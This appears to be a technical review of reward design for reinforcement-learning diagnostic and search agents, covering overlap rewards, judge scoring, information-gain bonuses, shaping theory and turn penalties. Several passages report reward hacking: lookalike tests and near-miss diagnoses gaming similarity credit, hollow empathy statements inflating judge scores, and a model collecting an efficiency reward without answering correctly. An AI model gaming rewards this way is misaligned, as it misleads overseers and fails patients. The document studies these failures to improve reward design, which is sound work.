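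The trained agent had a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.51 on MedR-Bench, which corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of about 0.40. We would expect this overlap if the agent learned to stop collecting documented tests once further ones added no reward, but it could be a coincidence, since averages don't show how much the cases vary.

### Lookalike tests and generic panels

Hsu and colleagues gave partial credit for tests similar to those in the record, which seems reasonable if, for example, the agent orders a brain MRI and the record lists a brain CT. They measured similarity with MedCPT, a model that compares medical texts. The agent learned to order tests that were worded like the documented ones but served a different diagnostic purpose. When they gave partial credit for similar diagnoses, the agent quickly settled on diseases that affected the right organ system but were wrong.

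The final version uses similarity only to find candidate matches for a requested test. A second language model then checks whether the request and the candidate are the same test, so a request for a similar but different test earns no credit.

The agent also failed when Hsu and colleagues trained it without an entropy term, a small bonus for keeping its choices varied. It began to order the same common panels for every patient, whatever the symptoms. An overlap reward probably contributes to this, because common tests appear on many lists and are a safe guess. An entropy term with a weight of only 0.001 prevented the problem. Hsu and colleagues give no figures for either failure, so it is hard to judge how serious they were.

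### What the ordered tests cost

The reward contains no prices, so Hsu and colleagues checked afterwards whether the agent had become more accurate by ordering expensive tests. They used the fee schedules of Medicare, the US public insurance programme, to price its orders on 100 hard cases.

| Agent | Average turns | Cost per case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 27-billion-parameter model | 3.02 | $841 | 0.46 |
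| o3-mini | 4.12 | $1,162 | 0.62 |
| MedAction-RL | 4.14 | $1,011 | 0.70 |

MedAction-RL cost about 13% less per case than o3-mini for a similar number of turns. It cost about 20% more than its starting model because it investigated for longer. It was not choosing more expensive tests, since its cumulative cost through the first four turns was lower than the starting model's. Hsu and colleagues call the estimates directional because prices vary between hospitals, countries and insurers.

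### Questions that the patient can answer

An agent that questions a patient has no list of documented tests to match. *DoctorAgent-RL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures relevance by the patient's reply. A language model plays the patient and is instructed to refuse questions that are unrelated to the complaint or repeat an earlier one. The doctor agent gains 1 point for each answered question and loses 2 for each refused one. Asking a question therefore raises this part of the reward, on average, only if the chance of an answer is above two-thirds.

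This rule penalises repeated and obviously irrelevant questions, but it can also reward useless questions that the patient is able to answer. Under the doctor agent's prompt, a question must also help the diagnosis to earn the point, but the reward formula checks only whether the patient answered. The rule could also penalise a useful question. For example, the doctor agent would lose 2 points for asking about allergies, a sensible safety check, if the simulated patient judged the question irrelevant to a stomach ache.

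The points for questions are large compared with those for the answer. The agent earns 5 points times the word-level F1 of its diagnosis, and the same for its treatment advice, so a perfect answer is worth 10. An agent that asks nine answerable questions and then gets both parts wrong earns 9, more than the 8 earned by an agent that asks two and reaches an F1 of 0.6 on both parts.

One would expect this reward to produce long conversations, but the results do not show that it did.

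| Training | Score for diagnosis and advice (out of 100) | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 6.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47.4 | 9.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 48.4 | 5.8 |
| Both | 53.9 | 8.6 |

Reinforcement learning shortened conversations slightly, with or without prior supervised fine-tuning. The 2-point penalty for refused questions may have offset the incentive to keep asking. The reward also subtracts 5 points for running out of turns without a diagnosis. Feng and colleagues did not train a version without the question reward, so the table shows that reinforcement learning helped, but not whether scoring the questions contributed.

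### A judge that scores every turn

In *DOCTOR-R1*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter doctor agent on conversations with simulated patients. After each turn, a judge built on the same model scored the agent's reasoning and reply on eight scales from −5 to 5. They gave the judge the conversation and a real doctor's reply for comparison.

In one of their examples, a woman with a suspected narrowing of the artery to a kidney refused imaging on privacy grounds and asked for alternatives. The agent asked about kidney function tests, pain and swelling, but did not respond to her request.

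| Scale | Weight | Judge's score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1.0 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Reasoning | 1.0 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Medical accuracy | 1.0 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Information gathering | 0.8 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Agreement with the real doctor | 0.7 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Completeness | 0.7 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Empathy and clarity | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Humility | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Total | 6.2 | | 22.3 |

The highest possible total is 5 × 6.2 = 31, so this turn earns 22.3/31 = 0.719. A negative safety score overrides the sum and sets the turn's reward to −1, while a negative score for reasoning or medical accuracy overrides it and sets the reward to −0.75. A separate score at the end is 1 for a correct diagnosis, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 0 for a wrong one.

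Information gathering, the scale closest to relevance, makes up only 13% of the total weight and has no veto. If the judge had given the question in the example the worst score on that scale and left the other scores unchanged, the turn would still have earned 0.51. In practice, a judge would probably mark down a pointless question on completeness or reasoning too.

Removing all turn scores from training lowered diagnostic accuracy from 60% to 52% on MAQuE, a benchmark of conversations with simulated patients. Scores on the benchmark also fell from 87.5 to 82.1 for relevant questions and from 93.8 to 63.2 for empathy.

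Lai and colleagues also tested parts of the turn reward on a second benchmark, HealthBench. Without the vetoes, the share of unsafe replies rose from 0.8% to 1.8%. Without the weights for empathy and humility, the communication score fell from 47.2 to 39.4, almost as low as with no turn scores. They did not remove information gathering by itself, so its contribution is unknown.

The judge's reliability is also uncertain. On 40 cases, Lai and colleagues report that its scores had a rank correlation of just over 0.24 with physicians' scores and just over 0.52 with GPT-4.1's. The agreement with physicians is weak for a score used to guide training, though Lai and colleagues treat these results as support for the judge.

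Early in training, the agent learned to raise its empathy score by repeating sympathetic statements that carried little information. Lai and colleagues read about 50 high-scoring conversations a day to catch such behavior, and adjusted the weights and vetoes in response. They say later reviews confirmed that this worked.

### Rules for useful evidence

Deep-DxSearch, the agent in *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning*, receives the patient's findings at the start and then searches medical databases. Fixed rules score what it retrieves by comparing it with the true diagnosis:

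- **Similar patients.** The agent earns 0.5 if a search of past patient records returns someone with the true diagnosis. Each such search costs 0.1, up to a total of 0.3. The whole score drops to zero if the agent fails to change at least two symptoms between consecutive searches.
- **Literature and general knowledge.** The score is the cube root of the share of words that match between the retrieved disease names and the true diagnosis. The cube root is generous to partial matches, so a share of one eighth earns 0.5, which gives the agent something to learn from early in training.

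The researchers found that training on everything at once worked poorly, so they trained in stages. They gave one part a weight of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, then finished with weights of 0.3 for each kind of evidence and 0.4 for the diagnosis.

Evidence counts for more than these final weights suggest, because the diagnosis score itself includes the similar-patient score, giving the latter an effective weight of 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. Finding a matching patient on the first search adds 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 to the total, while changing a completely wrong diagnosis into a perfect one adds only 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The conflict between rewarding evidence and rewarding correct diagnoses may be small in practice, since an agent that has found a patient with the same disease should find it easier to name the disease.

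The ablations, which removed parts of the reward one after another, support scoring the evidence. The researchers first removed a factor that lowers the reward for overused sequences of actions and serves a similar purpose to MedAction-RL's entropy term. Accuracy fell by about 4%, and the agent's searches became rigid. Removing the evidence scores next lowered accuracy by a further 6.6% on common diseases and 10.9% on rare ones. The size of each drop depends partly on the order of removal.

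A version trained only on the final diagnosis took about three steps per case, compared with more than 5.5 for the full version. When the evidence also supported other diagnoses, the diagnosis-only version included the correct one in its top five answers 45% of the time, compared with 71.1% for the full version.

However, rewarding evidence did not eliminate early stopping. Physicians reviewed 108 of the full version's failures on rare diseases and attributed 31 of them to the agent committing to an answer before it had enough evidence.

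## Relevance measured as information gained

Scoring a test by how much its result reduces uncertainty requires a probability for each possible diagnosis and a way to express the remaining uncertainty as a single number.

### Entropy and what a reply removes

That number is usually the entropy. If the possible diagnoses have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is 0 when one diagnosis is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Two equally likely diagnoses have an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

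In an invented example, a patient's abdominal pain has three possible causes, one of which is appendicitis. The agent orders a blood count, knowing that neutrophils are high in 80% of patients with appendicitis and 40% of patients with either alternative. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability of each cause, given the result.

| | Before the test | After a high count | After a normal count |
|---|---|---|---|
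| Appendicitis | 50% | 67% | 25% |
| Gastroenteritis | 30% | 20% | 45% |
| Kidney stones | 20% | 13% | 30% |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.03 | 0.86 | 1.07 |

A high count reduces entropy by 0.17 nats, while a normal count increases it by 0.04 nats because it leaves the agent with no clear favourite. The chance of a high count is 60%, so the expected reduction is about 0.09 nats. The expected reduction is never negative, even though a single result can increase entropy.

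Murphy and Saenz can calculate entropy exactly because they set every probability in their artificial cases. Their hidden state is usually the severity of the illness. They add the entropy reductions to the training reward:

R = U − 0.03n + λ[(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (Hₙ₋₁ − Hₙ)],

where U is the utility of the final action, n is the number of questions, Hₜ is the entropy after t questions, and λ is the weight on information. A repeated question earns nothing because its answer is already known. At λ = 0.1, the high blood count would earn 0.017, which is less than the 0.03 it costs to ask.

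### Related, informative and useful questions

A question related to the complaint may not reduce uncertainty, and even one that does may not affect what the agent should do. The value of information, which measures the effect on the decision, is the expected utility of the best decision made after seeing the reply minus that of the best decision made without it. A question is worth asking if this value exceeds the utility lost by asking it.

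Suppose a patient has a cough caused by one of two equally likely infections, and the right treatment is worth 1 and the wrong one 0.

| Question | Uncertainty removed | Value of information | Bonus at λ = 0.1 minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a fever? (equally common in both infections) | 0 | 0 | −0.030 |
| Which infection is it? (same treatment for both) | 0.69 nats | 0 | +0.039 |
| Which infection is it? (different treatments) | 0.69 nats | 0.50 | +0.039 |

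All three questions are related to the cough, so a reward for staying on topic would not distinguish them. The entropy bonus correctly gives nothing for the fever question, but it gives the same amount for identifying the infection whether or not the answer affects treatment. When the treatment is the same either way, the agent receives a bonus of 0.069 for a test that carries a penalty of 0.03 and does not help the patient. The penalty would exceed the bonus only if the bonus weight were below 0.03/0.69, or about 0.043.

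The bonus can also be too small for an important test. If a dangerous disease has a probability of 2%, the entropy is only 0.098 nats, so the average bonus for a perfect test is about 0.01 at the same weight. If missing the disease lowers utility by 10 units and the agent would otherwise send the patient home, the test is worth 0.02 × 10 = 0.20. The outcome reward reflects this value, but only in the rare cases where the patient has the disease.

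Murphy and Saenz's exact stopping rule uses the value of information. Calculating that value requires probabilities and utilities that most training environments do not supply, so researchers estimate the information gained and rely on the outcome reward to account for its effect on the decision.

### Using the probability of the true answer

During training, the software knows the correct answer and can check whether a turn made the agent more likely to give it. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, used this idea to train search agents, and called the method IGPO. After each turn, the software attaches the correct answer to a copy of the transcript and calculates the probability that the model assigns to it. The gain from turn t is

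gₜ = log π(answer | transcript to turn t) − log π(answer | transcript to turn t − 1),

with each log-probability averaged over the tokens of the answer. The update treats the gain as a fixed score, so it encourages the searches that raised the probability of the answer without training the model to recite the answer.

This measure can disagree with entropy reduction. In the blood-count example, a high count reduces entropy by 0.17 nats whatever disease the patient has. If the patient has appendicitis, the probability of the true answer rises from 50% to 67%, a gain of ln(0.67/0.50) = 0.29. If the patient has gastroenteritis, the probability falls from 30% to 20%, and the turn scores −0.41. An agent therefore can't earn this reward by becoming confident in a wrong diagnosis, but it can lose credit when a sensible test gives a misleading result. The two measures have the same average, about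 0.09, over both results and all three diseases.

Wang and colleagues tested IGPO on seven question-answering datasets, with up to ten turns and a live web search. The scores below are average word-level F1, out of 100.

| Reward in training | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only (GRPO) | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information gain only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both | 48.9 | 60.2 |

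The smaller model improved more, probably because it produces more all-fail groups, in which information gain can still differ between rollouts. Wang and colleagues also argue that the gain-only result shows the reward is not open to hacking. The result is encouraging because that agent was never rewarded for its own answers, but it shows only that no damaging shortcut appeared in these runs. IGPO doesn't penalize extra turns, so we can learn little from the experiment about when an agent should stop.

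Later results suggest a smaller benefit. *IG-Search* (2026) assigns the credit to the tokens of each search query. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it reached an average exact-match score of 43.0%, 1.6 percentage points above the best baseline that scored only whole rollouts. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a similar measure to choose which partly finished searches to continue.

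IGPO can penalise a correct discovery if the recorded answer is incomplete. In one training question, the agent had to name the author of *Childhood*, a title several writers have used. When it found Nathalie Sarraute, who wrote a book of that name but was not the recorded author, the turn scored −0.81. A diagnostic agent could similarly lose credit if its tests pointed to a disease that the record listed under another name.

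*TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by adding up the probabilities of all accepted answers. These probabilities come from a "teacher", a frozen copy of the agent that is updated from time to time. With its own copy as teacher, a 7-billion-parameter agent scored 41.7% exact match, compared with 37.3% when trained on the outcome alone. With other models as teachers, it scored 30.0% and 29.0%, although those models were at least as good at the task. Evidence that helps one model find the answer may not help another, so this kind of gain depends on the model that reads the evidence.

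*InfoPO* (2026) scores a question without using the correct answer. It hides the reply and measures how much the agent's next action changes. This comes closer to measuring whether the reply affects a decision, but the changed action may not be a better one. In the cough example, learning which infection the patient has could earn credit by changing the diagnosis the agent writes next, even if the treatment stays the same.

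### Counting and weighting the facts learned

*ProMed* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures information by the facts a medical agent collects. It splits each exam question into facts about the patient and withholds some of them. After each reply, the agent summarizes what it understands about the patient, and a second language model checks which of the facts the summary contains. The gain is the share of facts that are new, weighted by importance.

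The weights come from the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. It averages what each contributor adds over all the orders in which they could arrive. Suppose the agent gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 when it knows one or neither of two facts, and 0.8 when it knows both. The first fact to arrive adds nothing, and the second raises the log-probability by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Each fact comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets half of that, or 0.69. If the facts were tested separately, both would get a weight of zero, because neither changes the probability by itself.

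Ding and colleagues then use the softmax function to convert these values into positive weights that add up to 1. If the case also contains a third, useless fact with a Shapley value of 0, the weights are 40%, 40% and 20%, so the useless fact is worth half as much as an essential one. Even a misleading fact gets a positive weight. The agent therefore still has an incentive to collect facts that don't help it answer.

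ProMed was compared with GRPO on two sets of multiple-choice medical questions, MedQA and the Chinese-language CMB. Both methods started from the same supervised warm-up.

| Model | MedQA: GRPO | MedQA: ProMed | CMB: GRPO | CMB: ProMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 37.6% | 39.9% | 46.6% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 46.3% | 47.4% | 44.8% | 46.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 54.6% | 55.6% | 51.4% | 59.3% |

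ProMed did better in every comparison, but the 8-billion-parameter model's advantage on MedQA is smaller than the reported uncertainty of about 1.3 points on each score. Removing the information reward lowered this model's accuracy by 1.2 points on MedQA, and from 45.5% to 40.8% on CMB, which it wasn't trained on. Removing only the Shapley weights gave 54.6% on MedQA and 42.7% on CMB, so most of the benefit on unfamiliar questions comes from weighting the facts. However, these differences come from one model.

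The agent also asked too many questions on a set of everyday conversations. It chose correctly between asking and answering for 34.3% of clear questions, compared with 48.1% for the untrained model. Ding and colleagues call this caution desirable in high-stakes settings. GRPO did slightly worse, at 30.9%, so the information reward alone is unlikely to be the cause. Neither reward included a penalty for each question asked.

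### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, established when extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the agent receives

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from state s to state s′. The discount factor γ reduces the value of later rewards. In IGPO and TIPS it is 1, so later rewards count in full.

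Ng and colleagues proved that this extra reward never changes which policies are optimal. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that no other form guarantees this unless the designer knows something about the environment. For example, an agent that earns points for moving towards a goal but loses none for moving away can keep earning points by going in circles. A potential prevents this by taking back the points when the agent moves away.

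Entropy fits this formula. If the potential is minus the entropy and γ is 1, the added reward for a question is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it, which is Murphy and Saenz's bonus before weighting. Entropy depends on everything the agent has learned so far, but *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the result also holds when the potential depends on the history.

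When the reductions are added up, each intermediate entropy appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (Hₙ₋₁ − Hₙ) = H₀ − Hₙ.

The total bonus therefore depends only on the starting and final entropy. If the agent orders a blood count that lowers the entropy from 1.03 to 0.86 nats and then a CT scan that lowers it to 0.05, the total is 0.17 + 0.81 = 0.98 nats. An agent that went straight to the CT scan and ended with the same 0.05 nats would earn the same bonus and save a turn.

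### Why the usual bonus changes the best policy

The invariance result requires the potential to be zero in the final state of a task that ends, and this bonus does not meet that condition. The condition is needed because, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* explains, each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but no later step subtracts what the last one added. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the general formula for how shaping changes the return of a rollout with T steps, γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start), in which only the starting term is the same for every policy.

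Meeting this condition would mean setting the entropy to zero when the agent commits, even if it is still unsure. The act of committing would then earn the remaining entropy Hₙ, and the total would be

(H₀ − Hₙ) + Hₙ = H₀.

Every rollout of the same case would receive the same bonus. In the cough example, the agent would earn 0.069 for identifying the infection and the same 0.069 for committing without the test, so it would have no extra incentive to ask. If the designer added this constant to each rollout's GRPO score, subtracting the group mean would remove it, and the bonus would not affect training.

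The usual bonus omits this final term, so the agent receives more reward for ending with greater certainty. This can change the best policy, as the unnecessary test shows. Murphy and Saenz acknowledge this. They cite potential-based shaping as their motivation but do not claim that their reward leaves the best policy unchanged. They also found that the best weight depends on the task.

Telescoping limits the damage because it caps the total bonus at λH₀. With three possible severities, H₀ is at most ln 3, or 1.10 nats. At a weight of 0.1, the bonus can therefore offset the penalty for at most three questions that are useless for the decision.

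Xie and colleagues do set the final potential to zero in their proof that TIPS preserves the best policy. They train with proximal policy optimization, whose reward-predicting network would cancel the bonus here too if it were perfect, so the benefit presumably comes from making an imperfect network easier to train. The theorem concerns only the best possible policy, which a short training run may not find, so the size of the bonus can still matter. A 7-billion-parameter model did 11.9% better than with outcome-only training when the average bonus per turn was between 0.05 and 0.3, but only 3.1% better when it was between 0.3 and 1.0. In the higher range, a 4-billion-parameter model did 3.4% worse than with outcome-only training.

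Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee also assumes the potential stays the same throughout training. But an estimate based on the agent's own probabilities changes as the agent learns. Xie and colleagues deal with this by keeping the teacher fixed within each batch of rollouts.

### One score per rollout or credit for each turn

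Murphy and Saenz add the information bonus to the rest of the rollout's reward, so GRPO cannot credit the specific question that provided the information. Other methods calculate a separate reward for each turn.

Suppose an agent orders a blood count that removes 0.17 nats of uncertainty, a chest X-ray that removes none and a CT scan that removes 0.81, and then makes the correct diagnosis. A correct diagnosis earns a reward of 1, and the information weight is 0.1. The table compares three ways to assign the credit, before any normalisation.

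| | One score for the rollout | Each turn's reward plus all later rewards | Each turn's own share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood count | 1.098 | 1.098 | 0.10 |
| Chest X-ray | 1.098 | 1.081 | 0 |
| CT scan | 1.098 | 1.081 | 0.49 |
| Diagnosis | 1.098 | 1.000 | 0.50 |

IGPO adds later rewards to each turn, so that an early search gets credit for what it makes possible. But the useless X-ray then gets as much credit as the CT scan that follows it. IGPO reduces this problem by subtracting the group's average gain from every turn's gain, though the gains then no longer telescope. When that average is positive, a turn with no gain counts as a small loss, and extra turns lower the total even without an explicit penalty on turns.

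ProMed gives each action its own share of the reward. The last column shows the result if half of the reward for a correct diagnosis goes to the tests, in proportion to the information they provided. The X-ray now gets no credit, but neither does a question that helps only by suggesting a better next question.

In ProMed's ablation, replacing the separate rewards with one score for the rollout lowered accuracy from 55.6% to 54.6% on MedQA and from 45.5% to 45.0% on CMB. These differences are too small to show that separate rewards help.

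What to reward at each turn appears to matter more. Xie and colleagues compared several turn rewards under proximal policy optimization. Training with the outcome reward alone gave 37.3% exact match. Adding a reward for tool calls that ran without an error lowered the score to 29.5%, while rewarding information gain raised it to 40.9%. A version of the gain reward that ignored losses of information scored 35.2%, so penalising misleading turns may be as important as rewarding helpful ones.

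## Interaction length: turn limits, costs per turn and decaying rewards

Rewards for correct answers and informative tests give an agent little reason to stop. One more test might help, and if it doesn't reduce the reward, the agent may as well order it. A turn penalty makes the agent weigh each further test against giving its answer now.

### What should the agent save?

A designer may want to reduce turns, computation, spending or patient discomfort, and a penalty on one of these may not reduce the others. For example, an agent penalized for each turn can ask five questions in one message. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) trains agents that can make several tool calls in one step. It measures both the agent's usage and its budget in calls, so that three necessary calls in one step are not treated as excessive.

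Computation depends on tokens as well as tool calls. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model with a penalty on tool calls and tested it on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and code. At its most economical setting, the model made 59% fewer calls than the untrained model and wrote 45% less text. It also processed 67% less text, because every search result stays in the transcript and the model processes it again on each later turn.

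The number of turns is also a poor measure of financial cost, since the tests MedAction-RL ordered cost less than o3-mini's over a similar number of turns. Nor does it measure the burden on patients. A blood count and a CT scan each take one turn, so a flat penalty per turn favours going straight to the scan, which exposes the patient to radiation. A separate penalty for each test would avoid this, but someone has to choose the values.

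### Forms of turn cost

In the table, U is the utility of the final answer and n is the number of turns.

| Form | Reward | Cost of one more turn |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | U if n ≤ N, otherwise failure | nothing until the limit |
| Fixed cost | U − cn | c |
| Decay | γⁿ if the answer is correct, otherwise 0 | a share 1 − γ of the expected reward |
| Free allowance | U − c × max(0, n − B) | nothing up to B turns, then c |

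A hard limit, such as the 12 turns that Qiu and colleagues allowed DiagAgent, gives the agent no direct reason to commit to an answer at turn four instead of turn eleven. The agent only has to avoid wasting turns it may need later. A limit also does little to help an agent that is stuck. Ye and colleagues' untrained 9-billion-parameter model reached the limit of 20 calls on 15.6% of GAIA questions, and almost all of those answers were wrong.

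Allowing a set number of tests without a penalty avoids discouraging the first few, but it also leaves unnecessary tests unpenalized until the agent reaches that number. *ToolVision* (2026), which trains agents to use image tools, applies a penalty of 0.05 for each call beyond six.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, tested a decaying reward on mathematics problems. After a wrong answer, the model was told to try again. A correct answer on attempt n received a reward of 0.5ⁿ (0.5 on the first attempt, 0.25 on the second). They compared this with a reward that fell in equal steps (1, 0.8, 0.6 and so on) and with a constant reward of 1. Success rates were similar under all three, and the 0.5ⁿ reward led to about 10% fewer actions.

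In that experiment, each turn is an attempt at the answer and the interaction ends when one succeeds, so the model never has to decide whether it knows enough to answer. A diagnostic agent has to choose between answering and asking another question. If it would be right with probability p if it answered now, and p′ after one more question, a reward that decays by a factor of γ per turn makes asking worthwhile only if γp′ > p. At γ = 0.5, the question would have to more than double the chance of being right, so an agent that was 51% sure should always answer. At γ = 0.95, an improvement from 60% to 64% would be enough.

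Chai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *PARL-MT*, charge for each action. Their agents call functions during a conversation, for example to change a flight booking. The reward for one action is

r = α₁ × [correct format] + α₂ × [valid function call] + α₃ × [task completed] − λ × [action not empty],

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Whether this discourages long conversations depends on the weights. If α₁ + α₂ exceeds λ, every well-formed call adds to the reward, and the agent gains by making more of them. Chai and colleagues give no value for λ.

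On 50 test conversations, their trained agent was 40% accurate and took 23.3 steps on average, compared with 26% and 27.1 steps for the untrained model. The penalty may not explain the difference, because they also trained the agent to summarise the conversation and plan before each action, and they did not test the penalty separately. The summary requires an extra model run for every action, so fewer steps did not necessarily mean less computation.

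### When is another question worth its cost?

Let V(h) be the expected utility of the best decision the agent can make with history h. If it has already asked n questions at a cost of c each, committing now is worth V(h) − cn. Asking one more question and then committing is worth E[V(h′)] − c(n + 1), where h′ is the history including the reply and E is the average over possible replies. The agent should ask if the second amount is larger, which simplifies to

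E[V(h′)] − V(h) > c.

The left side is the value of information. The cost of earlier questions cancels out, so it should not affect the choice.

With this version, the agent looks only one question ahead and can stop too early. Two questions may be decisive together even if neither is useful alone, so the agent should compare their joint value with 2c. Murphy and Saenz's exact rule covers such cases because it accounts for every possible sequence of questions.

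Suppose an agent must choose between routine and emergency care. Routine care has a utility of 1 if the case is benign and 0 if it is serious, while emergency care has utilities of 0.6 and 1. If 20% of cases are serious, routine care has an expected utility of 0.80 and emergency care 0.68. A perfect test would let the agent choose correctly every time and earn 1, which is 0.20 more than always choosing routine care. If each question reduces the reward by 0.03, the agent can ask up to six questions to get the same information and still come out ahead.

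| Chance of a serious case | Utility of a missed emergency | Best choice without the test | Value added by a perfect test | Worth one question at 0.03? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | routine, 0.80 | 0.20 | yes |
| 2% | 0 | routine, 0.98 | 0.02 | no |
| 2% | −5 | routine, 0.88 | 0.12 | yes |

At 2%, the test adds less utility than a single question subtracts, so the best policy is never to ask. An agent that learns this policy will miss every serious case. It is correctly maximizing the stated utilities, though the result may look like a training failure or an exploited loophole. If the designer thinks a missed emergency is much worse than the utility table implies, the table should be changed. Setting the utility of a missed emergency to −5 makes asking worthwhile again.

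A question is also not worth asking if the agent is already sure enough that the case is serious. With the original utilities, emergency care becomes the better default once the chance of a serious case exceeds about 29%. Above that point, the question helps only by sparing benign patients unnecessary emergency care, which is worth 0.4 per benign patient. One perfect question with a penalty of 0.03 is therefore worth asking when the chance of a serious case is between 3% and 92.5%.

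The same reasoning applies to calls that may fail. If finding a missing fact earns 0.10 and each call carries a penalty of 0.03, a second attempt raises the expected reward if its chance of success is above 30%. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) sets its call penalty this way, so that a wasted call always loses reward but a retry with a realistic chance of success is worthwhile.

An agent can follow the rule only as well as it can estimate the benefit of asking. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that language models often misjudge whether they need a tool and whether it would help. Small predictors trained on the models' internal activity made better decisions for most of the open-source models tested. An overconfident agent tends to underestimate the value of another test, and a cost per turn gives it a further reason to stop.

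### Early diagnostic dialogue systems

Penalties for each turn were common in dialogue systems before researchers used large language models as agents. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Task-oriented Dialogue System for Automatic Diagnosis*, built a system that asked about symptoms and then named a disease. It learned from 568 records of children with one of four conditions. The system had a limit of 22 turns. It earned 44 points for a correct diagnosis, lost 22 for a wrong one or for running out of turns, and lost 1 for each turn.

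The trained agent succeeded in 65% of simulated conversations and took 5.11 turns on average. A system with handwritten rules succeeded in 23% and took 17 turns. A classifier that saw only the symptoms in the patient's first message was right 59% of the time, so the agent's questions seem to have helped a little.

Wei and colleagues used both a 1-point penalty and a discount factor of 0.9, and the discount can discourage questions more than the penalty does. Success and failure differ by 66 points, so the penalty alone should deter only questions that raise the chance of success by less than 1/66, or about 1.5 percentage points. An agent with a 65% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.65 × 44 − 0.35 × 22 = 20.9 points if it commits now. Discounting that reward by one turn reduces it by 2.1 points, about twice the penalty. With both in effect, a question would have to raise the chance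 of success from 65% to just over 70% to be worth asking.

Later papers changed the turn penalty in different ways. *End-to-End Knowledge-Routed Relational Dialogue System for Automatic Diagnosis* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) kept the rewards of 44 and −22 but subtracted 1 only when the agent asked about a symptom that was not on record. This makes the penalty partly a reward for relevance, since a question about a recorded symptom is not penalized even if the agent could already diagnose the disease.

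Liao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Task-oriented Dialogue System for Automatic Disease Diagnosis via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the explicit cost per turn. The agent earned 1 for success and lost 1 for failure, with a limit of 20 turns. They also added a potential-based bonus for symptoms found, with the final potential set to zero as Ng and colleagues' theorem requires. The only pressure to finish before the limit came from a discount factor of 0.95, which encourages delay when the agent expects to fail. With a 40% chance of success, committing to a diagnosis now is worth −0.20, but committing one turn later is worth −0.19 even if the agent learns nothing.

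### How much accuracy does a call penalty cost?

In *OTC* (short for "optimal tool calls"), Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) multiply the reward for a correct answer by a factor that falls as the agent makes more tool calls. A wrong answer earns 0 regardless of the number of calls. They report that when they instead added a separate reward for making fewer calls, the model learned to collect that reward without answering correctly.

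In the version for proximal policy optimization, the reward for a correct answer after m calls is multiplied by cos(mπ / (2m + c)). With c = 4, which was also the limit on searches, a correct answer earns 1 with no searches, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two and 0.50 with four. The baseline was Search-R1, trained by the same algorithm on correctness alone.

| Model and question set | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Searches without penalty | Searches with penalty |
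|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, Natural Questions | 40.3% | 35.5% | 1.74 | 1.01 |
| 3 billion, HotpotQA | 27.9% | 26.0% | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| 7 billion, Natural Questions | 44.9% | 44.6% | 3.28 | 1.04 |
| 7 billion, HotpotQA | 38.0% | 38.3% | 3.74 | 1.46 |

The larger model made 61% to 68% fewer searches with almost no change in accuracy. The smaller one searched less to begin with and lost up to 4.8 percentage points of accuracy, probably because fewer of its searches were redundant. The penalty may not have caused the whole reduction in searches, since Wang, Qian and colleagues also changed the prompt to tell the model to search only when necessary.

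*ToolSciVer* (2026) provides a cleaner test of OTC's efficiency term. It trained an agent to check scientific claims against charts, both with and without the term, and kept the rest of the reward the same. With the term, accuracy was 4.24 and 5.14 percentage points higher on two benchmarks, the agent made 0.74 calls per example instead of 1.05, and responses were about half as long.

Results on mathematics with a code tool are mixed. In a preliminary test of OTC on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, calls fell from 2.0 to 0.6 and accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition fell from 26.7% to 20.0%. *AdaTIR* (2026) adjusts the penalty to the difficulty of the problem. It reports 44.4% fewer calls and a 6.6-percentage-point gain in accuracy on the same competition, with at most one call per problem. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each change in accuracy amounts to about two problems.

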